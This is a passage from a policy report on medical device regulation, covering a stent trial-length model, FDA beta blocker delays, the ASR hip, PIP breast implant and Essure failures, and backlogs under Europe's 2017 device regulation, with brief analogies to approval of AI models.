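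The best trial length is the point at which the benefit of another month of testing equals the harm of delaying access by another month. This came to 17 months beyond the European requirement if the cost of longer trials deters no manufacturers, and European patients' surplus would rise by 6.7%. If the cost deters many manufacturers, the best length is 16 months beyond the requirement and the gain is 5.2%. The results are close because the first stents to drop out are mostly weaker ones that doctors would rarely have used.

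The paper's abstract calls American policy "indistinguishable" from the best policy. The American lag of 17 months for drug-eluting stents is almost exactly the estimated optimum, but the lag for all stents together was 10 months. The 95% confidence interval for the best length is roughly 8 to 24 months if many makers drop out and roughly 13 to 21 months if none do, so it includes 10 months only in the first case. The body of the paper more cautiously places the American lag "near" the confidence interval.

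The finding that Europe tested too little rests on the gains above, which assume that Europe learns nothing from American trials. Once Grennan and Town count that information, the best additional trial length for European patients falls to between 11 and 13 months, and the gain falls to between 2.0% and 3.1%. If they also count makers' profits and assume that many makers drop out, the gain is too small to distinguish from zero.

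In the model, the regulator sets how long trials must be but doesn't reject bad stents. Doctors act on the trial results. The study therefore supports requiring good evidence before sale, but it doesn't show that a public agency must make the final decision. A notified body that required the same trials and published the results could have produced much the same benefit.

Some testing also benefited the makers. The model predicts that with no testing, only 12.5% of patients who had an angiography would get a stent, because doctors would not trust the products. The figure rises to 24.0% with the European tests and to 27.9% with another year of trials.

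### Learning after a stent is on sale

Grennan and Town estimated that European doctors learned almost nothing about a stent's quality from using it. Nobody systematically linked the stents patients received to how those patients fared. Remembering a few bad outcomes is not enough for a surgeon to tell a stent with a 5% rate of repeat procedures from one with a 10% rate.

If doctors could learn as quickly from post-market surveillance as from a trial, at no additional cost, regulators would no longer have a reason to require trials beyond the old European level. Patients would get new stents at once, and doctors would learn which were best while using them. Total surplus would be 15% to 18% higher than with premarket testing alone. Grennan and Town estimate that an 18% gain would be worth $576 million a year in the United States, based on 640,000 procedures worth $5,000 each.

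Monitoring stents after sale costs money, and doctors do not assign stents to patients at random, so a stent may look bad because doctors used it in sicker people. But monitoring covers far more patients than any trial and can pick up rare harms. The faster doctors can learn about a stent after sale, the shorter the premarket trial should be.

### A rule for when testing is worth the delay

For a single product, a simpler rule captures much of this trade-off. Testing pays when:

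(chance of a serious defect) × (share that testing catches) × (harm avoided) > (months of delay) × (monthly benefit lost)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new implant has a 10% chance of a serious defect and that a trial would catch 60% of such defects. If a defective implant went on sale, 2,000 patients would die before anyone noticed the problem. The trial therefore prevents 0.10 × 0.60 × 2,000 = 120 deaths on average. It also delays the implant by 12 months. The implant would save eight lives a month compared with existing treatment, so 96 lives would be lost during the delay. The trial is worth running because this is fewer than the 120 deaths it prevents.

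The answer is sensitive to the inputs. If the implant saved 12 lives a month, the delay would lead to 144 deaths and the trial would do more harm than good. The same would be true if good surveillance revealed the defect after 1,000 deaths instead of 2,000, because the trial would then prevent only 60 deaths.

The rule leaves out the cost of the trial and the products that makers abandon because of it. It also leaves out much of the value of testing stents, which was helping doctors choose between products that were all reasonably safe. Patients were better off with a stent other than CoStar, for example, even though CoStar was not dangerous in the way that a fractured defibrillator wire is.

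### Beta blockers and the cost of waiting

Critics of the FDA argue that it worries too much about approving harmful drugs and too little about delaying good ones. When the agency approves a harmful drug, the victims are easy to find and Congress holds hearings, but when it approves a good drug late, few of the people who died waiting can ever be identified. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, who could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a new drug.

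The critics' favourite example is beta blockers, a family of heart drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* has since used it as the opening argument against requiring AI models to be approved before release.

The FDA approved the first beta blocker, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain. It then held back newer ones while it waited for long-term animal studies, because it suspected that some caused tumours. In November 1981 it approved timolol for preventing second heart attacks, and estimated that this would save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, pointed to evidence from as early as 1974 that beta blockers prevented second heart attacks. At the FDA's estimated rate, seven years of delay comes to between 45,000 and 70,000 deaths.

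Other totals are higher. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* reports an FDA claim that approval could save up to 17,000 lives a year, and infers that as many as 100,000 people may have died. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress* cites an estimate of 119,000 by Louis Lasagna of Tufts University, exactly seven times 17,000. These look like the same multiplication with a different annual figure, not independent estimates.

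The trials from the 1970s give less support to a seven-year delay than the totals suggest. The main one, *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975), compared practolol with a placebo in 3,038 patients recovering from a heart attack. Significantly fewer patients died on practolol, although the benefit was almost entirely in those whose attack had damaged the front of the heart. But the investigators had to stop early because practolol was causing serious reactions in the eyes, skin and lining of the abdomen, and they recommended using a different beta blocker.

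William Wardell, a leading critic of the FDA, said practolol could have been saving 10,000 American lives a year. He thought doctors could by then make its side effects trivial compared with that benefit. Gieringer's list of drug disasters includes practolol, with about 1,000 injury claims in Britain, 100 of them severe. The FDA's caution spared Americans these injuries, but partly by luck, because the agency was worried about a different risk, tumours.

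A smaller trial, reported in *Practolol in acute myocardial infarction* (Barber, Boyle and colleagues, 1976), found no reduction in overall deaths among 298 heart attack patients, although those with a fast heartbeat did better. With so few patients, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

In the mid-1970s, a regulator had good reason to think that beta blockers as a group prevented deaths. But the drug tested in the largest trial was unsafe for long-term use, and the timolol trial that led to the 1981 approval was not published until April 1981. The FDA took seven months to act on it. The agency's own estimate of the benefit implies that about 4,000 to 5,800 people died because of that delay. These deaths are the part of the total that is easiest to blame on the FDA.

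The rest depends on the further assumptions that the FDA would have approved a safer beta blocker on the 1974 evidence and that doctors would have started prescribing it straight away to everyone who could benefit. Gieringer concedes that American doctors could already have prescribed propranolol for this purpose, though many were reluctant to use drugs in ways the FDA had not approved. He also notes that drugs for high blood pressure were little used for years after approval. Wardell argued that the FDA's policy had itself held back research on beta blockers. If he was right, the agency was also responsible for some of the time it took to get good evidence.

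The benefit of a drug can also change over time. *Secondary prevention with beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* (2026) describes a recent trial in which patients who stopped taking beta blockers had more hospital stays for heart problems than those who continued, but no more deaths or heart attacks. This is a reason not to multiply one year's estimate of lives saved by many years. It does not refute the earlier results, because the patients in this trial had already had treatment and doctors now have other ways to treat heart attacks.

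Gieringer also estimated that delays to new drugs of all kinds would lead to between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade. He took the fall in American death rates from 11 diseases or groups of diseases between 1950 and 1977, asked experts how much of it was due to drugs, and assumed that each year of delay would postpone all of those gains by a year. He called the inputs best guesses. Most of the gains came from drugs approved before 1962, when FDA delays were relatively short, so the estimate is more a projection than a count of people who died waiting. He weighed it against disasters that the United States avoided, such as the one caused by thalidomide, a sedative that led to severe birth defects. Thalidomide might have harmed another 10,000 to 19,000 babies if the FDA had approved it.

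Stronger evidence that delay harms patients comes from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay the FDA fees that fund faster reviews. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* reports that the quicker access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. The law sped up the review of finished trials but did not shorten the trials. Time spent waiting for a reviewer adds to the right-hand side of the rule and almost nothing to the left. The critics therefore have a much stronger case against slow review than against long trials, and the stent study, which is about trials, does not contradict it.

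### Why other products may differ from stents

In a summary for the LSE's business blog, Grennan and Town advise care in applying their results to other products. When they reran the model with different inputs, the best trial length changed a great deal. In each range below, the first figure assumes that trial costs deter many makers, and the second assumes that they deter none.

| Change to the model | Best additional trial length | Gain to patients |
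|---|---|---|
| None | 16–17 months | 5.2–6.7% |
| New stents vary half as much in quality | 1–5 months | 0.1–0.2% |
| New stents vary twice as much in quality | 19 months | 12.1–13.7% |
| Trials are a fifth as informative | 0–1 months | 0.0–0.1% |
| Trials are five times as informative | 10–12 months | 14.2–15.3% |
| Trials cost five times as much | 7–17 months | 1.7–6.7% |
| No stents are on sale beforehand | 7–8 months | 5.4–6.1% |

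Long trials make the most sense when products vary a lot in quality and trials are informative but not perfect. A longer trial is hardly worth the wait if trials reveal little, and unnecessary if a short one is informative enough.

Patients waiting for a new stent could usually get an older one, so they lost less by waiting. When Grennan and Town removed all existing stents from their model, the best additional trial length fell by more than half. Patients lose more from a long trial when their condition has no other treatment.

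The interventional cardiologists who chose stents were also unusually well informed, since they are a small group of specialists who follow new trials closely. When buyers are generalists or members of the public, published trials may do less to steer them away from a poor product, so a regulator may have to keep it off the market.

Grennan and Town inferred the quality of each stent mostly from how often doctors chose it, rather than from patient outcomes. For the stents with trial data, their quality estimates matched the rates of repeat procedures. They also assumed that testing requirements don't affect the supply of new inventions. If strict testing discourages companies from starting research, the drawbacks of testing are greater than they estimated.

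The study also could not measure the value of basic safety testing, because it compares a moderate amount of testing with a larger amount. Europe and the United States both required detailed engineering information about a stent, and European makers generally had to run at least a small clinical trial. None of the stents in the study went on sale with almost no clinical evidence, as some other implants did.

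## Hip implants, breast implants and Essure: how patients were harmed

Three well-documented failures show how harmful devices got past the people who were supposed to check them, which recall rates do not reveal. Each device took a different route to patients. Europe and the United States both allowed DePuy's ASR hip onto the market because it resembled older hips. The French company PIP changed the filling of its breast implants after a notified body had approved its production. Essure, a sterilisation implant, passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Together, the three products reached more than 1.2 million people.

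### The ASR hip

In a conventional hip replacement, the surgeon fixes a metal stem in the thigh bone. A ball on top of the stem turns in an artificial socket. In hip resurfacing, the surgeon keeps most of the bone and caps it. Manufacturers hoped this would suit younger, more active patients, who were likely to outlive a conventional implant.

DePuy Orthopaedics, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, launched the ASR hip implant in 2003. It came in a resurfacing version and a total hip version, the ASR XL, both with a metal ball that moved against a metal socket. According to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014), both versions reached the European market as equivalents of implants already on sale.

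| Version | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| ASR resurfacing | CE-marked by equivalence, on sale from 2003 | Never approved as a complete system; 510(k) clearance in December 2003 for the heads alone, for replacing half the joint |
| ASR XL total hip | CE-marked by equivalence | 510(k) clearance of the socket and ball in August 2005 |

DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) makes the case for US clearance of the ASR total hip in one sentence. The company names three older products and bases equivalence on "similarities in design, material composition, and intended use". The summary cites no clinical data. One of the three was a metal liner for DePuy's Pinnacle socket, whereas the ASR socket was a single piece of metal with no liner. The FDA accepted the argument, although the ASR was a Class III device.

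The older products had predecessors of their own. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) counts 95 devices, or parts of devices, in the ASR's ancestry. Each new device has to be similar only to the earlier ones its manufacturer names, so small differences can add up until the newest product has little in common with the oldest.

A hip implant's similarity to an earlier one also poorly predicted how long it would last. The Birmingham hip, an earlier metal-on-metal resurfacing implant, had done well, and surgeons had to replace only one of 440 over an average of 3.3 years. The ASR wore much faster because of its design, and the metal particles it shed could damage the surrounding tissue.

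Surgeons measure such failures by the revision rate, the share of implants they have to replace. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* cites figures from Australia's national registry, where the five-year rate was 10.9% for ASR resurfacing and 4% for all other resurfacing hips. In England and Wales, the rate for ASR resurfacing was 7.5% after three years, more than twice the British benchmark of about 1% a year, or 3% over the same period.

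Some hospitals found higher rates, such as 18.2% after an average of 2.9 years at one Spanish hospital, according to *Assessment of Patients with a DePuy ASR Metal-on-Metal Hip Replacement*. The registry figures are a better guide to the whole population because a single hospital has few patients and may examine them unusually closely. *Living with a recalled implant* reports that about 93,000 people had received an ASR by the time of the recall.

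The Australian registry first reported the high revision rate in 2007, and British surgeons raised problems at conferences and in journals the following year. DePuy initially advised surgeons to position the implant differently. It withdrew the ASR in Australia at the end of 2009 and everywhere else in August 2010. Wienroth and colleagues also report that internal studies commissioned by DePuy between 2005 and 2011 had pointed to engineering problems. The company never accepted that the hip was defective and said it had discontinued it because of falling demand. In 2013, Johnson & Johnson offered about 8,000 American claimants a settlement estimated at $2.47 billion.

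Some of the delay occurred because it was hard to tell from the early data whether failures were due to a bad implant or to chance. But the 2009 report of the registry for England and Wales showed that the ASR had the highest revision rate of any resurfacing hip. The registry did not report the ASR to the British regulator, the MHRA, until April 2010. The MHRA then issued an alert about metal-on-metal hips in general, and surgeons could keep implanting the ASR until DePuy withdrew it.

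A trial before sale could have found the problem. The physicians who traced the ASR's ancestry argued, as RAPS reports, that comparing it with conventional hips in the Australian registry showed its high revision rate after only nine months. A randomised trial would need about 380 patients in each group, followed for three years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revision rate from 3% to 7.5%. Such a trial would be about twice the size of the American trial of the SAPIEN heart valve. Patients would have lost little by waiting, because conventional hips already worked well.

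The FDA kept the complete resurfacing system off the US market but allowed a total hip with the same kind of metal socket. The stricter test may deserve only part of the credit for keeping the resurfacing system out, because patients abroad had already tried it. Legal Examiner, a legal blog, dates a confidential FDA letter about problems with the system's clinical data to August 2009. By then the system had been on sale abroad for six years, and the Australian registry had been reporting high revision rates for two years.

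The FDA later ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study complications and patients' cobalt and chromium levels. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012), the agency recommended collecting data on the first eight years after surgery. By then, surgeons had implanted the hips in large numbers.

### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants in France. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. Europe then moved breast implants into Class III, so PIP also had to submit the implant's design. In March 2004, TÜV certified the design, which specified a silicone gel from the supplier Nusil.

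By then, PIP had been using another gel for well over a year. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, dates the switch to October 2002. The substitute was a cheaper industrial-grade silicone, according to *Europe Has A Chance To Force Medical Device Companies*, an article by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. French inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants, FDAnews reports. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early, so the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution. Courts later convicted PIP's executives of fraud.

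TÜV gave PIP advance notice of its audits, and PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel whenever they knew auditors were coming. TÜV did not take implants from the production line for testing. According to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015), TÜV maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves.

But the auditors had also checked PIP's purchasing department. PIP deleted records of its unapproved gel purchases from the computer system but left its records of Nusil gel purchases unchanged. Those records showed no purchases in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain Nusil gel.

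TÜV argued that purchases were hard to compare with production because PIP bought many materials, made several kinds of implant and might have been using up old stock. That could explain a modest shortfall, but it is a weaker defence for a whole year without purchases. The judges noted that TÜV could simply have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

French courts took ten years to settle whether TÜV was at fault. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015. In 2017, in a case brought by a German patient, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all necessary steps to find out.

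France's highest court applied that test in 2018 and overturned the ruling that had cleared TÜV. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the judges relied on a statement that TÜV's side had checked the raw material records, which should have led it to investigate further. Two appeal courts found against TÜV in 2021. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected another 6,205 claims because the documents did not prove the women had the certified model. The Paris court limited TÜV's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin.

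In May 2023, France's highest court upheld the Aix court's finding that TÜV had been negligent but sent the question of damages to another court. The Aix judges had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, which was before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have exposed it.

Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018) reports that the courts in the criminal case had recognised TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud. The criminal and civil findings are compatible because PIP deceived TÜV and TÜV could have discovered the fraud. The law firm CMS concludes in *French PIP/TÜV decision* that a notified body cannot use a manufacturer's fraud as a defence if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it.

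Under the European test, a notified body has to investigate when it sees warning signs, but it has no general duty to open the records where the signs might be. TÜV lost partly because its auditors had looked at the purchasing records, so an auditor who looked at less might have had a better defence. The auditors told investigators, however, that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, which somewhat weakens the incentive to skip those records. A clear duty to make unannounced visits would still have been simpler, and the Aix judges thought that one such visit would have exposed the fraud.

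Complaints from patients and doctors would have revealed the fraud much later. TÜV's lawyers cited a French government report that PIP's rupture rate was around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, similar to other manufacturers' rates, and rose only at the end of 2009. That figure depends on reported ruptures, and much of the reporting in Europe came through the manufacturers. ICIJ says British regulators had worried for years about PIP's "tendency to draw inappropriate conclusions" when it examined removed implants.

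In May 2000 the United States refused to authorise PIP's silicone implants, so American women did not get them. The refusal cannot have been due to the fraud, because PIP changed the gel more than two years later. TÜV said nobody had told it about the American decision.

### Essure

Essure consisted of small metal coils that a doctor placed in the fallopian tubes. Scar tissue grew around the coils and blocked the tubes. The procedure needed no incision or general anaesthetic and could take ten minutes, whereas the usual alternative, tubal ligation, is surgery to close the tubes.

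The FDA approved Essure in November 2002 after an expedited review. According to *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* (Zou, Davis and colleagues, 2023), the evidence came from studies in which every woman received the device. Such studies can measure how many women become pregnant, and a pilot study in 2001 had reported no pregnancies. But pain and bleeding are common in women who have never had an implant, so researchers needed a comparison group to learn whether Essure made these problems more frequent.

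The follow-up was also short for a device meant to last for life. The FDA's *Review of 522 Interim Report* notes that nobody knew whether the scar tissue and coils would keep the tubes closed past 24 months. As a condition of approval, the FDA required the manufacturer to follow the women in the trials for five years, but still without a comparison group.

Doctors had performed more than 750,000 Essure procedures worldwide by 2013. Women reported persistent pain, heavy bleeding, coils that had pierced the uterus or moved into the abdomen, and unplanned pregnancies. A 2015 study found that women with Essure were about ten times as likely to need another operation within a year as women who had keyhole sterilisation.

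The FDA's advisory panel met to discuss Essure in September 2015, nearly 13 years after approval. The following February, the agency ordered Bayer, which by then made the device, to compare it with tubal ligation. The agency also required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a label, and a checklist for doctors to discuss with patients. In April 2018, it restricted sales to doctors who used the checklist.

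Bayer stopped selling Essure in the United States at the end of 2018, though the FDA had not withdrawn its approval. According to MedTech Dive, the company stood by the device's safety and called the withdrawal a business decision. Sales in Europe had already ended in 2017, after a notified body suspended the CE certificate and Bayer decided to leave every market except the United States.

Reports to the FDA helped reveal the problem but could not show how common it was. Zou and colleagues found 4,994 reports about Essure from the first ten months of 2018, and Bayer had submitted about 90% of them. In a random sample of 500, 71% described surgery to remove the device. This is not the removal rate among all women with Essure, because women without problems have little reason to file a report. Some reports may also be duplicates, and many described events from years earlier.

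The study that the FDA ordered in 2016 provides better evidence. Interim results that the FDA published in 2020 showed more chronic pelvic or lower abdominal pain, abnormal bleeding and additional gynaecological surgery with Essure than with tubal ligation, but similar pregnancy rates. The original trials had therefore assessed Essure's effectiveness reasonably well but missed much of the harm.

In the final report of a separate long-term study, 19.5% of women had their device removed within ten years, according to the FDA's *Information for Patients and Health Care Providers*. This figure includes women who had it removed during unrelated surgery or at their own request, so the share removed because of complications may be lower.

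Essure's withdrawal also made it harder to learn what the device had done. Bayer could no longer recruit as many women for its study as planned, so the FDA extended the follow-up of those already enrolled from three years to five. In October 2022, the agency rated the study's progress inadequate because too many women in both groups had dropped out of contact.

### Hidden safety data in Europe

The United States at least had a public database that included problems with Essure. In 2017, the FDA received more than 870,000 reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions possibly linked to medical devices, and anyone could search them. But ICIJ found 2,100 reports over five years that were filed as injuries or malfunctions even though the patient had died.

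European countries collected similar reports but did not publish them. When journalists working with ICIJ requested the reports under freedom of information laws, the most common reason regulators gave for refusing was manufacturers' commercial interests. Some also cited patient confidentiality or the cost of answering. Erik Hansson, a European Commission official, argued that publishing reports before anyone had confirmed a link to the device would cause unnecessary worry.

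His argument depends on investigations usually producing an answer. The Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten obtained 81 completed investigations into high-tech implants and found that more than half were inconclusive. In 34 cases, the device had never gone back to the manufacturer for analysis. If regulators publish only confirmed faults, patients and doctors may never hear about many suspected ones.

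Regulators also relied on manufacturers to investigate their own products. The British regulator investigated one in three reports itself in 2008 but only one in 100 in the first ten months of 2018. It said it now looked for trends across many reports, which can be a better way to find a faulty batch. That approach works only if manufacturers pass on reports and describe them accurately, and regulators had reason to doubt PIP.

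Evidence from before approval was no easier to obtain. British officials told the *BMJ* that even a list of the highest-risk devices on sale "would not be helpful or beneficial", according to *Europeans are left to their own devices*. In an internal document, the officials' agency acknowledged that devices could come into widespread use "without any organised monitoring" of how patients fared.

Secrecy kept useful information from surgeons, including the discussions of the MHRA's expert group on metal-on-metal hips. The FDA's 2009 letter about the resurfacing system was also confidential, so European surgeons who were still implanting the system could not learn of the agency's doubts from the letter. But secrecy was not the main reason the ASR stayed on sale so long, because the registries had published its revision rates.

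### The FDA's list of 12 European failures

In 2012, the FDA used failures like these to defend its own system, which industry groups, patient advocates and some members of Congress were proposing to change. The agency compiled its report on the 12 devices that only Europe had approved, and a newspaper obtained it in April. *Internal FDA Report Slams European Regulation of Medical Devices as Ineffective* (Gaffney, 2012) quotes the FDA official William Maisel, who said that the agency had been expecting questions about the data it demanded and that the report was "the evidence."

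According to FDAnews' *EU-Style Device Approval Poses Patient Safety Risks, FDA Says* (2012), the report argued that notified bodies often accepted laboratory tests, literature reviews or small trials, which could fail to reveal that a device was dangerous or ineffective. The FDA usually wanted randomised trials for new high-risk devices, so it was more likely to discover these problems before sale.

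The 12 cases make that mechanism plausible, but the FDA chose them because the devices had proved harmful or useless. They don't show how many European devices it held back in total. If it held back 15, its record would be excellent, but if it held back 600, it would have mostly delayed devices with no known fault.

Public Citizen, an American consumer group that favours stricter regulation, objected to an industry study of recalls on much the same grounds in *Report critical of U.S. medical device approval process is flawed*. A critic of the FDA could also make an opposing list of harmful devices that the agency allowed onto the market, including the ASR XL and Essure.

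The ASR, PIP and Essure cases are well known because so many patients were harmed. They are useful for working out which checks failed, but cases selected this way cannot show which approval system failed more often.

### What a different approval test would have caught

Weak evidence before sale was the main cause of the ASR failure and a major cause of the Essure failure. A risk-benefit test with a proper trial would probably have stopped the ASR, because its high revision rate appeared within a few years and was easy to measure. The ASR total hip was cleared in the United States because the 510(k) process did not require such a trial. A public agency made that decision, but this did not help patients because the agency asked only whether the new hip resembled older ones.

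Essure went through risk-benefit approval, so replacing conformity-based approval with risk-benefit approval would not have helped. The FDA would have needed to demand better evidence under its existing test, with a comparison group, longer follow-up and pain among the main outcomes. Regulators can weigh only the harms that someone has measured, and a developer of general-purpose AI may test thoroughly for some harms and not look for others.

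No approval test, not even a randomised trial, would have caught PIP's fraud, because the company submitted implants filled with Nusil gel and sold others filled with industrial gel. An unannounced visit or a call to the supplier could have exposed the fraud years earlier, although the European industry group Eucomed is right that no regulatory system "can fully guard against fraud" (quoted in RAPS, 2013). An AI developer could likewise submit one version of a model for examination and deploy another, so a regulator would need some way to check that they were the same.

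Slow detection made all three failures worse. PIP sold implants with the wrong gel for more than seven years, and the FDA took 13 years to convene its panel on Essure. Registry data revealed the ASR's fault sooner, but nobody with the power to stop its sale acted promptly. Better surveillance would have helped under either approval system if someone had been required to act when a device's failure rate passed a set limit.

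Secrecy is also largely independent of the choice of approval test. Europe could have kept its notified bodies and required them to publish the clinical evidence behind each certificate, and the FDA could have published its reasons for refusing a device on sale elsewhere. Neither step would have required longer trials or delayed a good device.

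## Europe's 2017 device regulation: a conformity system made stricter

After the PIP and metal hip failures, the European Union rewrote its device law. Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation, kept conformity assessment, and manufacturers still choose and pay a notified body. But it requires more clinical evidence than the 1993 directive did and puts notified bodies under closer supervision. This makes it a rare test of what happens when a conformity system becomes stricter. Getting a certificate now typically takes more than a year, the EU has repeatedly postponed its deadlines, and the European Commission wants to relax some of the rules. Studies cannot yet show whether patients are safer.

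Some legislators wanted to go further. In 2013 Dagmar Roth-Behrendt, who was steering the bill through the European Parliament, proposed a review like the FDA's premarket approval (PMA), though Citeline's *Compromise Sought On Device Reform Proposal In European Parliament Committee* reports that she was willing to accept less. Her committee then approved a compromise that the head of the industry group Eucomed called a "PMA in disguise", according to Citeline's *EU Parliament Panel OKs Pre-Market Review Process Derided By Industry*. The final law left the decision with the notified bodies.

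### What changed for a high-risk implant

The regulation normally requires a clinical investigation (a study of the device in patients) for implants and Class III devices. It makes exceptions for modified versions of a manufacturer's own device, older devices that already have enough clinical data, and familiar products such as screws, staples and dental crowns.

A manufacturer can still avoid a new study by claiming equivalence to an existing device, but this has become much harder. The two devices must be similar enough in technical, biological and clinical characteristics that their safety and performance would not differ in a clinically significant way. If the older device belongs to another company, the manufacturer needs a contract that gives it full and continuing access to that company's technical documentation. Few companies have a reason to give a competitor this access, so in practice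 most equivalence claims for high-risk implants have to rely on the manufacturer's own earlier products.

The regulation does not specify how many patients a study needs or how long it should follow them. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues, 2025) quotes a consultant who was asked when clinical evidence is sufficient under the new rules and replied, "no one knows". A manufacturer may therefore learn only after running a study that its notified body wanted a different one.

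For a new Class III implant, the notified body must also send its assessment of the clinical evidence to a panel of independent experts. The panel has 21 days to decide whether to give an opinion and must deliver any opinion within 60 days in all. Like an FDA advisory panel, it cannot block a device, but a notified body that does not follow its advice must explain why.

The notified bodies had to apply for authorisation again. Teams that include experts from the Commission and other member states now assess them alongside the national authority, which makes it harder for a lenient country to authorise a weak body. The bodies must visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. For Class III devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that purchases of materials match the number of finished products, a comparison that would have exposed PIP.

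The regulation also provides for a public database, Eudamed. For each Class III device or implant, the manufacturer writes a summary of safety and clinical performance, the notified body validates it, and the public can read it. The summary contains less than the full clinical file, but far more than outsiders could see under the directive. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, use of Eudamed became mandatory only in May 2026, nine years after the regulation became law.

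### Applications, certificates and waiting times

The best figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission funds. The researchers regularly ask every notified body for totals from its own records, and all 53 replied in March 2026. The results are close to administrative data, although the bodies do not all count the same way and a few have changed their methods.

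Europe had about 75 notified bodies for devices in 2014. By March 2023, almost two years after the regulation took effect, only 39 had qualified under it or the related regulation on diagnostic tests. The number had risen to 53 by February 2026, and 52 of these could certify medical devices.

| Date | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 | 1,616 |
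| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 6,130 |
| February 2024 | 20,424 | 6,978 | 13,446 |
| February 2025 | 28,489 | 12,177 | 16,312 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 14,888 |

The last column does not show the length of the queue, because 9,724 of the applications were for changes to certificates that manufacturers already held. Excluding those, manufacturers filed about 23,200 applications and received about 9,700 first-time certificates and 1,000 refusals, which leaves roughly 12,500 applications without a result. The true number would be lower if manufacturers had withdrawn many applications, and higher if single applications often produced several certificates.

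It is unclear whether the backlog is shrinking, because the two sources disagree. The Austrian figures show fewer new applications than certificates in the year to February 2026, about 4,400 against 5,800. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the notified bodies' association Team-NB, reports more applications than certificates for its 41 members in 2025, about 5,000 against 4,300. Some bodies changed their counting methods during the Austrian study, which lowered its application totals and probably explains part of the discrepancy.

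RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that the total number of certificates, including those for diagnostic tests, doubled in 2024 and grew by 45% in 2025. Because the total keeps growing, the percentage would fall even if notified bodies issued certificates at a constant pace. The number of certificates Team-NB's members added fell by 7%, from 5,565 in 2024 to 5,161 in 2025.

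A Class III implant normally needs one certificate for the manufacturer's quality system and another for the product. Of the 39 notified bodies that had issued both by February 2026, 51% said the process took 13 to 18 months from the signing of the contract, 31% said 19 to 24 months and 10% said longer. These percentages count each body equally, however many certificates it has issued. Reaching a contract took less than two months for 65% of applications, but more than six months for about 1,300.

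For comparison, the FDA's median review took just under a year for the high-risk devices that Kadakia and colleagues studied. The European and US review times are measured between different events, but any lead Europe still has probably comes from the trials it does not require rather than from faster review.

### Why the queue formed

As an invented example, suppose notified bodies can review 6,000 files a year and receive 6,000. If new rules make each review take 50% longer, the same staff can finish only 4,000 a year, and the backlog grows by 2,000 files a year. After three years, a new applicant waits 18 months for its review to start. The delay is the same however good the rules are. Europe made its backlog worse by requiring new certificates for devices already on sale when the number of notified bodies had fallen by about half.

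Gemmell (2026), in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, blames the backlogs on a shortage of notified bodies facing a "massive influx" of complex applications. The official data only partly support this explanation. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of the figures published in August 2025, reports that files spent 58% of the process time with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body. Many files also arrive incomplete. In February 2026, only 14 of 52 notified bodies said that more than half of submissions were complete, and 15 said that fewer than a quarter were.

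Notified bodies rarely cite a lack of staff when they refuse an application. Of the 524 reasons they recorded, 30 were a lack of staff, 156 were that the product fell outside the body's authorisation, and 131 were that the application was incomplete. A busy body may instead accept an application and let it wait, or discourage a manufacturer from applying, and the survey does not count these cases.

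More bodies have meant more certificates but not a clearly shorter wait. In IPN's published summary, 60% of bodies took 13 to 18 months to issue the pair of certificates and 29% took 19 to 24 months. The latest figures are similar. Additional assessors can shorten the time before someone reads a file, but they can do little about the months a manufacturer spends answering questions, and there will be many questions while nobody agrees on how much evidence is enough.

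### Postponed deadlines and withdrawn products

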